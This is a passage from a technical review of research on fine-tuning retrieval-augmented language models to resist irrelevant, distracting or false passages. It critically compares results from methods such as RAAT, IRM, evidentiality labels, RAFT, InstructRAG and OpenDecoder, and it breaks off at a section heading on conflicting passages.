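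Shen and colleagues report only averages, and their no-passage scores come from separately trained models. A model with mixed training could therefore match those models' average while getting different questions right. Shen and colleagues have released their models' outputs, so others could compare the answers question by question.

The distracting passages were also a limited test, because they lacked the answer but were not written to assert a false one. A model that copies any plausible match would do well on the thieves passage but still be misled by the Jabba the Hutt example.

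Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, treat related, unrelated and false passages as separate kinds of noise. When they added one kind to a gold passage, unrelated text hurt capable models relatively little, and less than the other two kinds did. They warn that the benefit of noisy training depends heavily on the mix of noise and that a poor mix can make a model overfit.

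Their method therefore has no fixed ratio. At each step, it computes the training loss, a measure of error, for four versions of a question: one with only the gold passage and three with a different kind of noise added. It then minimises

L_max + *w* × (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses and *w* is a chosen weight. The first term concentrates training on the version that currently gives the model the most trouble, and the second keeps the four from drifting apart. Fang and colleagues report clear improvements for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under all three kinds of noise, but they also trained it to classify the passages, which may account for part of the gain.

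### Multi-step and conversational questions

After training with 50% noise, Shen and colleagues' models were still 6.5 points below the ideal fallback on MuSiQue and 6.9 on TopiOCQA, compared with about 4 on AmbigQA and SciQ. As a share of the ideal score, the MuSiQue gap is by far the largest, at about a third. The larger point gaps on MuSiQue and TopiOCQA come entirely from the Vicuna models. The two Llama 2 models were slightly closer to the ideal on those datasets than on AmbigQA and SciQ.

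Shen and colleagues suggest that the models need more training data to handle longer inputs, since MuSiQue supplies several passages per question and TopiOCQA supplies a whole conversation. Results from Liu and colleagues are compatible with this. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 7,000 questions per dataset, each with gold passages and three distracting ones. Ordinary LoRA training raised accuracy from 61.4% to 86.1% on HotpotQA and from 53.7% to 95.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their modified attention added only one or two points. The evidence was always present in these tests, so they show that a model can learn to find evidence for multi-step questions among noise, but not that it can answer from memory when the evidence is missing.

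Liu and colleagues also found that untrained models usually did better when the question came before the passages. Llama 3.1 processes text from left to right, so a question placed last cannot affect how it processes the passages. Shen and colleagues put the question first, so the order cannot explain the remaining gaps in their results.

How the distracting passages were chosen may explain part of the MuSiQue gap. One question asks for the father of the creator of the White Rabbit. A passage that says only that Lewis Carroll created the character could count as distracting because it lacks the final answer, but it supplies half of the evidence. A model would do best to combine the passage with what it already knows about Carroll's father, and training it to choose between the passage and its memory may not teach it to do that.

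Conversational questions are difficult in a different way. In one TopiOCQA conversation about guinea pigs, the user asks "which club is associated with it". The model has to work out what "it" refers to before it can tell whether a passage is relevant, and a mistake could lead it to accept a bad passage or reject a good one.

Yoran and colleagues' results show that multi-step questions do not always weaken the fallback. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, their model with mixed training scored 41.6 with random passages, close to the 42.2 of the model trained and tested without passages. Their training examples included the intermediate questions and answers, with a separate search for each step, whereas Shen and colleagues trained only on final answers. Breaking the task into steps may make noise easier to handle because the model answers one simple question at a time. But random passages are also easier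 to dismiss than the distracting ones in MuSiQue, and no experiment has compared the two training methods on the same passages.

Training models to reason through more steps may matter as much as training them on noisy text. In controlled training experiments, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply when test problems required more steps than the training examples. When those examples had up to 15 steps, continued pretraining, which updates the whole model, made the model robust to irrelevant context even if the examples contained none.

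## Whether stronger models still need selected training passages

Most of the models fine-tuned in these experiments were no stronger than Llama 2. Results from models without this fine-tuning suggest that a stronger model might handle noise without carefully chosen training passages. When Fang and colleagues added a related but unhelpful passage to a gold one, Llama 2's score fell by 12.1 EM points with 7 billion parameters, 7.0 with 13 billion and 5.2 with 70 billion. ChatGPT-3.5's score fell by 3.6.

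Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, fine-tuned models of different strengths to test whether the choice of training passages still matters for stronger ones. They conclude that the gains from complex training methods "drop off dramatically" as models become more powerful, but their tables support a narrower conclusion.

### The same questions with different passages

Ding and colleagues used HotpotQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a much smaller set of factual questions. In the main comparison, each training question came with one passage, and only how that passage was chosen varied. During testing, every model received Contriever's top five results, whether or not they contained the answer. The table shows EM averaged over the four datasets.

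| Training passage | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Gold, dropping questions without one | 35.6 | 41.4 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Gold if available, otherwise top result | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Top result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Any of the question's results, at random | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Top, low-ranked or random | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
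| A result for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |

In the paper, a "random" document is one of the question's own search results, so it is usually on topic and may contain the answer. An "irrelevant" document comes from another question's results. The row "top, low-ranked or random" refers to the mixture that Yoran and colleagues used.

Gold-only training, shown only in the second row, gives the lowest score of any training method in the table for all four models. Compared with training on the top result, it lowers the score by 6.0 points for Llama 2, 7.8 for Llama 3, and about 3 for each of the two Qwen models. Llama 3, the stronger Llama model, was therefore no less sensitive to gold-only training than Llama 2.

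The questions without a gold passage probably helped Llama 3 because their passages often lacked the answer, which gave the model practice with failed searches. Dropping them also makes the training set smaller, which could explain part of the loss. But a shortage of examples should hurt most on a small dataset, and keeping these questions raised the model's score by only 1.1 points on WebQuestions, which has 2,474 training questions, compared with 7.9 on HotpotQA, which has 90,447. Ding and colleagues did not separate the two effects by dropping an equal number of questions at random.

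The other five ways of choosing a passage give similar scores, but the differences between them do not clearly shrink as models improve. The spread between the best and worst of the five is 2.3 points for Llama 2 and 3.3 for Llama 3. Without WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions, the spread instead falls from 3.1 points for Llama 2 to 2.3 for Llama 3.

The paper opens with a more dramatic example, in which the gap on TriviaQA between the best and worst of four methods falls from 14.65% for Llama 2 to 4.36% for Llama 3. These are relative differences, equivalent to 7.4 and 2.5 points, and the four methods do not include gold-only training. For Natural Questions, the paper reports a fall from 21.87% to 7.90%, but the figure for Llama 3 again leaves out gold-only training. When that method is included, the scores in the paper's table give gaps of 33% for Llama 2 and 26% for Llama 3.

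### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Ding and colleagues then compared training on gold passages, using the top search result when there was no gold passage, with training on randomly chosen search results across more models. They report that gold passages work better for models up to about 3 billion parameters and that random results work better for larger ones. They attribute this to small models needing passages with a direct answer, while larger ones can learn from less orderly material. The table shows EM scores.

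| Model | HotpotQA, gold | HotpotQA, random result | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, random result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 19.1 | 18.1 | 19.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23.7 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.2 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.3 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33.7 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
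| Llama 2 70B | 34.3 | 34.9 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.7 | 39.9 | 44.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36.7 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 40.0 |

The best evidence for the reversal comes from the Qwen models on Natural Questions. Random results trail gold passages by 3.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters, improve relative to them with each increase in model size, and lead by 1.1 points at 72 billion. On HotpotQA, most of the differences are too small to show a trend.

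Llama 3 70B has the highest scores in the table, but its EM on both datasets is higher when it is trained with gold passages than with random results. Random results gave the lowest EM of the four training methods that Ding and colleagues tried on it. By F1, random results were slightly ahead of gold passages on HotpotQA and level with them on Natural Questions. The EM results suggest that stronger models don't need less selection, since the strongest model is the exception. Model size also doesn't reliably indicate strength here, since Mistral 7B beats Qwen 2.5 72B on Natural Questions.

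Several details make small differences hard to trust. Ding and colleagues report one learning rate for all their training, although the best rate can vary with model size. They also kept each model's default sampling settings, which can add chance variation to the answers. For Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions, the EM and F1 scores for random results match those for top results to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

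Another possible explanation, which does not depend on model strength, is that random search results resemble the test input more than gold passages do, because the test uses ordinary search results. In another experiment, each training question came with three passages. As the researchers replaced gold passages with random results one at a time, average EM rose from 42.0 to 43.8 for Llama 2 and from 45.5 to 47.0 for Llama 3. Both gains are what one would expect from Akimoto and colleagues' advice to match training to use. But more passages did not always help, since Llama 3 scored 48.3 after training with a single random result.

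### Two losses that penalise unequal performance

Ding and colleagues also tested two special training losses. The first, Fang and colleagues' retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), takes the largest of its four losses for a question and adds *w* times the squared gap between the largest and smallest.

The second method, which the paper calls invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises the variance across retrieval conditions, such as gold passages, top results and noisy results. If R₁ to R_m are the losses in *m* conditions, it minimises

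L_IRM = Σ R_e + β × Var(R₁, …, R_m),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. This formula belongs to a variant known as V-REx.

Suppose a model's losses in four conditions are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. With *w* = 0.1, the value Fang and colleagues chose, RAAT minimises 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 1.26, so it focuses almost entirely on the worst condition. With β = 1, IRM minimises 2.9 + 0.097 ≈ 3.0, so all four conditions affect the result.

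A model can reduce either penalty by doing better with bad passages or by doing worse with good ones. Equal performance is a reasonable aim for RAAT, because every version of the question includes the gold passage. It makes less sense for IRM when some conditions lack the evidence. If a model has not memorised who owned the Millennium Falcon, it should do much better with the passage that names Lando Calrissian than with one about a novelist. Penalising that difference discourages the model from using good evidence.

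With IRM, Llama 2 averaged 46.7, five points higher than when trained on the top result. WebQuestions contributed about three of those points. Llama 3 averaged almost the same with IRM, 46.9, but this was 2.3 points lower than when trained on the top result. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint may interfere with a strong model's ability to learn from clean input. But the weaker Qwen 1.5 did not benefit from IRM either. It scored 37.7, lower than with any choice of passage except gold-only training. Llama 2's large gain is therefore not enough to show that IRM helps weak models in general.

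RAAT scored 40.6 for Llama 2 and 44.3 for Llama 3, lower than training on the top result in both cases. For Llama 3, even training on passages retrieved for other questions worked better than RAAT. Ding and colleagues did not report RAAT scores for the Qwen models.

RAAT looked much better in Fang and colleagues' own experiment. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 82.2 EM after RAAT, compared with 69.6 after gold-only training and 70.9 after training on Yoran and colleagues' mixture. But the model also reached 79.7 when trained on all four versions of every question without RAAT's special loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing each question with several kinds of noise, or from the larger number of examples, and the special loss added 2.5 points. RAAT chose the version with the false passage for 3,165 of its 9,000 updates and the version with the unrelated passage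 for 1,371.

The formula Ding and colleagues give omits the noise-classification task. This omission probably doesn't explain the poor results in the later paper, because removing the task lowered Fang and colleagues' average by only 0.5 points. The tests differed more. Fang and colleagues always supplied a gold passage and at most one noisy passage.

### Learning the answer format

Training on passages retrieved for other questions raised Llama 3's score from 34.8 to 45.9, even though these irrelevant passages gave it almost no practice at finding evidence. That gain of 11.1 points compares with 14.4 points from training on the top result. For the two Qwen models, training on irrelevant passages produced about four fifths of the largest gain from any choice of passage.

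Much of this improvement may come from learning to answer in the form that exact match accepts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is the clearest example. Without training, it got no exact matches on WebQuestions but an F1 of 13.1, so its answers shared some words with the references. It may have replied in sentences, even though its prompt contained three examples of short answers. The rise in its average score from 2.2 to about 40 is weak evidence about how well it handles noise.

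Training with irrelevant passages could also teach facts, because the target answers are still correct. Natural Questions supplied 79,168 training questions, and some of the knowledge in them could help with the test questions. Training could also teach the dataset's conventions, such as whether answers use full names or give only the year for dates.

Results from other datasets give a rough idea of how much the effect of training on HotpotQA carries over. The next table shows EM for Llama 3 8B before training, after training on HotpotQA, and after training on the dataset used in the test. Training always used the top retrieved passage.

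| Test dataset | No training | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| WebQuestions | 27.0 | 30.2 | 54.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 |

If training mainly taught the model to handle noisy search results, most of the gain should carry over to a new dataset with the same retriever. On WebQuestions, only 3.2 of the 27.7 points carried over. On TriviaQA, where the untrained model already did well, training on HotpotQA worked slightly better than training on TriviaQA itself. So a small part of the improvement is general, but most of the gain on the other two datasets depends on something specific to them.

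Ding and colleagues use these transfer results to argue that strong models generalise well after simple training. That holds for most choices of training passage. After HotpotQA training on passages retrieved for other questions, Llama 3 scored 33.8 on Natural Questions and 61.4 on TriviaQA, within a point of the version trained on top-ranked results. But after training on gold passages alone, it scored 30.3 and 58.7, no better than without any training.

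The format explanation can be tested directly by training a model on questions and answers without passages, then giving it search results. When Yoran and colleagues did this, the model gained 7.1 points with top results, compared with 9.8 points from mixed training. They also compared a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a trained 13-billion-parameter one on Natural Questions. Without passages, the larger model scored 38.4 and the smaller one 34.1. With top results, the smaller model, now trained on mixed passages, scored 45.7 and the larger one 42.4. Learning the format should have helped the smaller model in both tests, so training on passages probably also improved its use of them.

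### Confidence and attention

Ding and colleagues suggest that special training may help strong models less because these models are naturally better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. On HotpotQA, without the special training, Llama 2 was more confident in its wrong answers (95.8%) than in its right ones (93.8%), whereas Llama 3 was more confident in its right answers (97.5%) than in its wrong ones (91.3%).

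The comparison with Llama 2 is unreliable because only 3.3% of its answers before training counted as correct. The pattern also doesn't appear in the Qwen family, where the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 4.3 points for Qwen 1.5 and 4.0 for the newer Qwen 2.5. Llama 3 also remained badly overconfident. Its average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93%, but only 23.3% of its answers were correct by exact match.

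Training still widened the gap between Llama 3's confidence in right and wrong answers, from 6.2 points to 11.0 with gold passages, 12.8 with random results and 15.2 with IRM. The IRM loss produced the widest gap but not the best accuracy. Neither the gap nor accuracy directly measures whether a model recognises good evidence. A model can be confident because it remembers the answer, or because a distracting passage contains a plausible one.

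The evidence from attention comes from a single question with five passages. The untrained model answered wrongly and paid little attention to the passage containing the right answer. The models trained on top results, on random results or with IRM focused on that passage in layers 9 to 16. But it was also the first passage in the prompt, so a preference for the first position could produce the same pattern. Akimoto and colleagues' attention experiments, which covered a whole set of test questions, are much stronger evidence.

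### Harder passages

The choice of training passages may matter more when they are selected for difficulty. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned models on passages that scored high on their measure of distraction. These models were up to 7.5% more accurate than models fine-tuned on passages from standard retrieval. Ding and colleagues did not test passages selected this way. Their random and top results contain whatever mistakes Contriever makes, so both papers can be right.

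Other retrievers can also produce more harmful noise than Contriever. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) combined a gold passage with growing numbers of distracting passages from different retrievers. Passages from e5, a stronger retriever, reduced accuracy more than those from BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but lost accuracy with distracting ones. As the four tested models received more search results from e5, their accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell sharply. A test with five results from Contriever could miss this problem.

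Ding and colleagues later published a revised version of their paper as *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*. According to an online summary, this version adds a test on RAGuard, a benchmark of political fact-checking with misleading evidence. The gap between the best and worst training methods was 21.45% for Llama 2 and 1.92% for Llama 3. This is the clearest sign that the difference between methods is shrinking, but the gap could also be small because every method failed to a similar degree. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, found that every model it tested did worse with the retrieved evidence than without it. In 2026, some far stronger models still failed under noise.

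## Training the generator to identify its evidence

Most of the training methods so far give the generator the right answer and leave it to work out which passages to use. Training then rewards a right answer even if the generator took it from the wrong passage or from memory. Other methods also train the generator to identify the passages that hold the evidence, which could teach it more directly to recognise correct evidence.

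### Predicting which passages hold the evidence

*Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2021) examines 50 wrong answers that FiD gave on Natural Questions. Faults in the dataset explained 23 of them. In many other cases, the retriever found the evidence but FiD relied on a different passage. Asked who was the last person executed in the United States, FiD paid most attention to a passage about Billy Bailey, the last person executed there by hanging. The passage shares most of the question's words, and a model trained only on answers can learn to follow such spurious cues.

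Training a model to recognise evidence requires a label for each passage. A common shortcut is to label every passage that contains the answer string as evidence. Asai and colleagues checked 20 questions and found that in 30% of cases such passages did not support the answer. For a question about who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, the passage mentioned Dmitri Mendeleev, the expected answer, but described the work of John Newlands.

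They obtained better labels without hiring annotators:

1. They trained an ordinary FiD model on questions and answers.
2. They split the top 20 passages for each training question into two groups of ten, and ran FiD ten times on each group, leaving out a different passage each time.
3. If FiD failed only when one particular passage was missing, they labelled that passage as evidence. If it succeeded only when one was missing, they labelled that passage as misleading.
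4. They trained a small classifier on these labels, together with the evidence that human annotators had marked in Natural Questions. The classifier saw the question, the correct answer and one passage.
5. The classifier then labelled every passage in the generator's training data.

If only one passage in a group names Lando Calrissian, removing it should make FiD fail on the Falcon question. But if two passages name him, FiD can still answer if either one is removed, so neither gets a label in step 3. Passages also go unlabelled if FiD has memorised the answer. The classifier is useful because it can recognise evidence that the removal test misses.

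Asai and colleagues checked a sample of the final labels on Natural Questions and found about 95% of them correct. Labels for other tasks may be worse, because the human-marked evidence came only from Natural Questions. In one dialogue about when skateboards were invented, the removal test labelled a passage about electric skateboards as evidence.

The new generator has a second decoder that predicts the label of each passage. Training minimises

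L = L_answer − λ Σᵢ log p(eᵢ | q, pᵢ),

where L_answer is the usual loss on the answer, eᵢ is the label of passage pᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the second task. Unlike the classifier, the generator doesn't see the correct answer, so it has to recognise evidence from the question and the passage alone. The part that writes the answer doesn't read these predictions. The second task can therefore help only by changing the encoder that both decoders share.

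The table shows the ablations, which remove parts of the method. FaVIQ is a fact-checking dataset in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Training | Natural Questions (EM) | FaVIQ (accuracy) | Wizard of Wikipedia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46.9 | 67.8 | 16.9 |
| With evidence labels from simple rules | 47.3 | 69.1 | 18.0 |
| With labels from the classifier, without step 3 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 17.7 |
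| Full method | 47.9 | 69.6 | 17.9 |

Predicting the evidence adds 1.0 to 1.8 points. On FaVIQ and Wizard of Wikipedia, labels from simple rules provide most or all of that gain, although the rules for these two datasets used extra information from the datasets, such as the title of the gold article. Asai and colleagues write that their labels help on all three datasets, but the simple rules scored 0.1 points higher on Wizard of Wikipedia.

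They also examined 192 FaVIQ claims for which the new model and FiD gave different verdicts and paid most attention to different passages. The new model focused on the more relevant passage in 43% of cases and FiD in 14%, with ties in the rest. This suggests that the labels improved the choice of evidence, though the researchers judged relevance themselves. The gain in accuracy is smaller, partly because with only two possible verdicts, a model can be right even when it relies on a bad passage.

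The results for harder questions are less clear. On the hard questions in TriviaQA, the new model scored 36.0 and FiD scored 37.1, although the paper's text describes the new model as better. The two models tied on the easy questions, so the new model could not have led overall, as reported, by 67.7 to 67.1 if it had done worse on the hard ones. The paper may have swapped two of the scores.

### Quoting and explaining the evidence

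A larger language model can write out its judgement before it answers. In RAFT, Zhang, Patil and colleagues trained Llama 2 to quote the relevant sentences word for word as it reasoned towards the answer. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for the training examples. Training on this reasoning as well as the answers, rather than on the answers alone, raised accuracy from 25.6% to 35.3% on HotpotQA and from 59.1% to 74.0% on questions about Hugging Face's machine-learning models, but lowered it from 86.6% to 85.0% on a similar dataset about Torch Hub.

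Some RAFT training examples contain only distracting documents, but the target is still the correct answer. The model therefore has to memorise the answer, which suits RAFT's purpose of preparing a model for questions about one fixed collection of documents. The best share of examples with the gold document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write explanations for its own training. They gave it a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and told it to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. They then trained the same model to produce that explanation from the question and passages alone. When at least one passage contained the answer, 98% of the explanations contained it too. Their reasoning could still be unsound, because this check covered only whether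 the answer appeared.

The table compares this training with answer-only training. A reply counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Dataset | Untrained | Answers only | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.3 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.4 | 73.9 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| ASQA | 40.0 | 43.8 | 47.6 |

PopQA has questions about facts of varying popularity, and ASQA has ambiguous questions that need longer answers. Explanations help on every dataset, but the scoring exaggerates the gain because a longer reply is more likely to include the right string. When GPT-4o judged the answers to Natural Questions instead, the lead over answer-only training shrank from 9.1 to 4.6 points. Answer-only training was also a weak baseline, doing no better than the untrained model on two datasets.

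Wei and colleagues also trained a model on explanations that Llama 3 had written without seeing the passages, so the explanations could not identify the useful ones. The model still scored 64.5% on PopQA, a gain of 3.5 points over answer-only training, compared with 5.2 for the full method. On ASQA, the gain was 1.4 points, compared with 3.8. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to explain an answer before giving it, whether or not the explanation identifies the useful passages.

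Another version replaced the written explanations with a fixed template that identified the passages containing the answer string. It scored lower than answer-only training on PopQA (59.6%) but higher on ASQA (46.3%). Training a model to point to passages can evidently lower accuracy when the passages are selected by string matching, which often selects the wrong ones.

### Answer-only and explicit training compared

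Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision most directly. They trained Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The 50,000 training examples came in equal parts from Natural Questions, Wizard of Wikipedia, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Each example had 40 passages from the e5 retriever, far more than in most of the earlier experiments.

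In "implicit" tuning, the model learned to give the answer directly. In "explicit" tuning, it learned to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before giving the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the example paragraphs for training, using the known answers. If no passage supported the answer, Gemini was instructed to explain the answer from its own knowledge, so the examples also covered failed searches.

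Jin and colleagues tested the models on nine datasets not used in training, with up to 40 passages per question. Implicit tuning beat both the untrained chat models and models trained on questions and answers without passages. Explicit tuning did better still. The paper shows the comparison only in charts, based on 1,000 questions from each dataset, or all of them if it had fewer.

In one printed example, the question was which English chemist discovered the most elements. The untrained Gemma answered "William Hyde Wollaston" and the implicitly tuned model answered "William Ramsay". The explicitly tuned model picked out a passage saying that Humphry Davy had discovered nine elements, and correctly answered Davy. Its output added that the answer could change if another document showed that an English chemist had discovered more.

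The comparison changes several things at once, so what looks like an ability to recognise correct evidence may have other causes. The explicit model was trained on text written by a stronger model, while the implicit model was trained only on the answers. The explicit model could also write up to 256 tokens instead of 32, and was instructed at test time to analyse the documents. The Davy reply runs to several sentences, so the scoring must accept an answer surrounded by other text. This may favour longer replies, as it did for InstructRAG.

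A fairer test would include a third model that learns from explanations of the same length, written by the same stronger model, that don't judge the passages. Wei and colleagues came closest to this control when they used explanations written without passages, which kept two thirds of the gain on one dataset and about a third on the other. Asai and colleagues avoided the problem because their generator writes no extra text, and they found gains of 1.0 to 1.8 points. These results suggest that learning to judge passages helps, but that much of the larger improvement comes from reasoning before answering.

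This is partly compatible with Shen and colleagues' claim that models don't need a separate step for judging relevance. Implicit tuning clearly works, but even with much more data it doesn't remove all the harm from noise. With 5,000 training examples, the tuned Gemma's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59.4% with ten passages to 55.8% with 40. With 200,000 examples, it fell from 62.8% to 59.8%. The extra data raised accuracy throughout, but the loss from adding passages shrank only from 3.6 to 2.9 points, with no steady trend at the training sizes in between.

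Models also learn different things from implicit tuning depending on the retriever used in training. Models trained on passages from BM25 did better with Contriever, which makes similar mistakes, than with less similar retrievers. Models trained on e5 passages generalised better to BGE, which resembles e5. Training on a mixture of BM25 and e5 passages worked best with all four retrievers. If the models had learned a general ability to recognise evidence, the choice of training retriever should have mattered less.

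Jin and colleagues also found that training with 40 passages gave the best results even when the test used fewer. This goes against Akimoto and colleagues' advice to train a model under the conditions in which it will be used, at least for the number of passages.

### Can one attention layer filter noise?

The theoretical argument from Liu and colleagues might explain why some of the harm remains after implicit tuning. The first of its two parts concerns how a model recognises relevance. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To tell that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to connect it with its subject, Bob, and with what the question asks about Bob. Attention compares only two tokens at a time, so the model has to combine information from several comparisons.

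Liu and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot do this for long inputs unless its capacity grows almost in proportion to the input's length. Capacity here means the size of the token vectors times their numerical precision times the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer). They offer only a conjecture for models with many layers, and accept that a model such as Llama 3, with 32 layers, should in theory have enough capacity.

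The second part assumes that the model can recognise noise and asks whether fine-tuning can make it ignore that noise without disturbing anything else. The original attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where the x's are token vectors and W is a matrix of parameters. Fine-tuning changes it to

xᵢᵀWxⱼ + xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Ideally, noise tokens would get a weight of zero, and relevant tokens would get the weights the original model would give them if the noise were absent.

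Suppose two relevant tokens should have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If fine-tuning adds 3 to both scores, their ratio stays the same. If it adds 3 to the first and 3.5 to the second, the weights become about 0.48 and 0.52, and the order reverses. Let ξ be the difference between the largest and smallest adjustment among the relevant tokens. To keep each of their weights within a fraction ε of the ideal, the theorem requires approximately

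ξ ≤ ln(1 / (1 − ε)).

For an error of 5%, ξ can be only about 0.05, but a noise token needs a far lower adjustment. Lowering its score by 5 relative to the relevant tokens cuts its weight relative to theirs by a factor of about 150. The proof drops a term that isn't always small, but comparing the relevant tokens directly gives a similar limit, ln((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)).

The theorem describes what fine-tuning would have to achieve, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning cannot achieve it. If earlier layers have marked all relevant tokens in the same way, a simple ΔW can use that mark to raise their scores equally. The difficulty depends on how cleanly the token vectors represent relevance, which the proof doesn't establish.

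The argument also depends on the original attention pattern being worth preserving. Fine-tuning could instead produce a new pattern that both filters noise and supports reasoning. Liu and colleagues reply that the two tasks compete for limited capacity. They support this partly with an upper bound on the model's error that rises with noise, but the error itself can stay the same when the bound rises.

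A third assumption is that the same attention head both filters and reasons. One head could instead filter while another reasons, which Liu and colleagues agree would be ideal. They doubt that fine-tuning can achieve this without making the model lose other abilities, but they don't test it.

Their own experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning works well, though their modified attention seems to help further. Across five datasets, with gold passages always present among distracting ones, LoRA raised Llama 3.1's average score from 50.2 to 72.0. Adding the modified attention raised it to 74.2, so ordinary LoRA achieved about 90% of the total improvement. With the question placed first, ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters averaged 74.6, almost the same as LoRA with the modified attention (74.7). Adding the modified attention to full fine-tuning raised the score to 76.4 and also improved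 the other two models' scores.

These tests lack a condition with only the gold passages, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from noise. Other experiments suggest that learning to handle noise may involve the predicted trade-off, but that it was small in these cases. Shen and colleagues' models, on average, used gold passages about as well after mixed training as after gold-only training. When Jin and colleagues added retrieval examples to a general chat training set, Gemma's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 56.9% to 60.3%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.90 to 5.60.

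### Using the retriever's scores

Another approach relies partly on the retriever to judge relevance. The retriever scores each passage, but an ordinary generator doesn't receive those scores. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses them in the generator's attention calculation. It divides each passage's score by the highest in the set, then multiplies the attention scores of that passage's tokens by the result before applying softmax. The question and the instruction get a factor of 1. The full version also uses scores from a language model that ranks passages and from a model that predicts how well the search has gone.

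Multiplying an attention score by a small factor lowers the token's weight if the score is positive but raises it if the score is negative. For example, a factor of 0.5 changes 4 to 2 and −4 to −2. The generator therefore has to learn how to use these factors. Mo and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with them, using lists that mixed good search results with lower-ranked and random passages.

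The table shows average F1 on five datasets. In the noisy test, three lower-ranked results and two random passages replaced the bottom five of the ten results.

| Method | Ordinary results | Noisy | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | 29.7 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| InstructRAG | 26.0 | 24.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenDecoder | 34.9 | 34.2 | 27.7 |

Using the retriever's scores without the other scores or the training on noisy lists raised the average from 29.7 to 32.7 with ordinary results and from 22.8 to 25.7 with random passages. Mo and colleagues suggest that when every passage is irrelevant, low relevance scores shift attention to the question and let the model rely on stored knowledge. But dividing by the highest score always gives the best passage a factor of 1, however bad it is, so the gain with random passages probably has another cause, such as what the model learned during training.

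InstructRAG's low scores seem to contradict Wei and colleagues' results. F1 penalises long replies, which explains some of the difference. On the measure Mo and colleagues call EM, InstructRAG scored slightly higher than answer-only training with ordinary retrieval results, at 29.5 to 28.2. (EM here probably accepts replies that merely contain the answer, since it is higher than F1 for some methods, which is impossible for strict exact match.) With random passages, however, InstructRAG was far behind on both measures, and its F1 of 9.8 was below the 18.5 that the untrained model scored with no passages. Training a model to explain the evidence apparently doesn't ensure that it will use its own knowledge when the passages contain no evidence.

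OpenDecoder's noisy test suits its method, because the added passages are mostly ones that the retriever already scores low. But Amiraz and colleagues found that the retriever tends to rank the most distracting passages high. For the Falcon question, the passage about the thieves and the false one about Jabba the Hutt could both score high because of their topic. The retriever's scores would then direct the generator towards the passages most likely to mislead it.

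## Passages that state something false or do not settle the question

A passage is relevant if it bears on the question and correct if what it states is true. The passage saying that Han Solo won the Falcon from Jabba the Hutt is as relevant as the one that names Lando Calrissian, but it is false. Training on gold and irrelevant passages doesn't teach a model to tell whether a relevant passage is correct if none of the training passages contains a wrong answer, because the model can then do well by repeating the answer from any on-topic passage that contains an answer.

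### When two passages disagree

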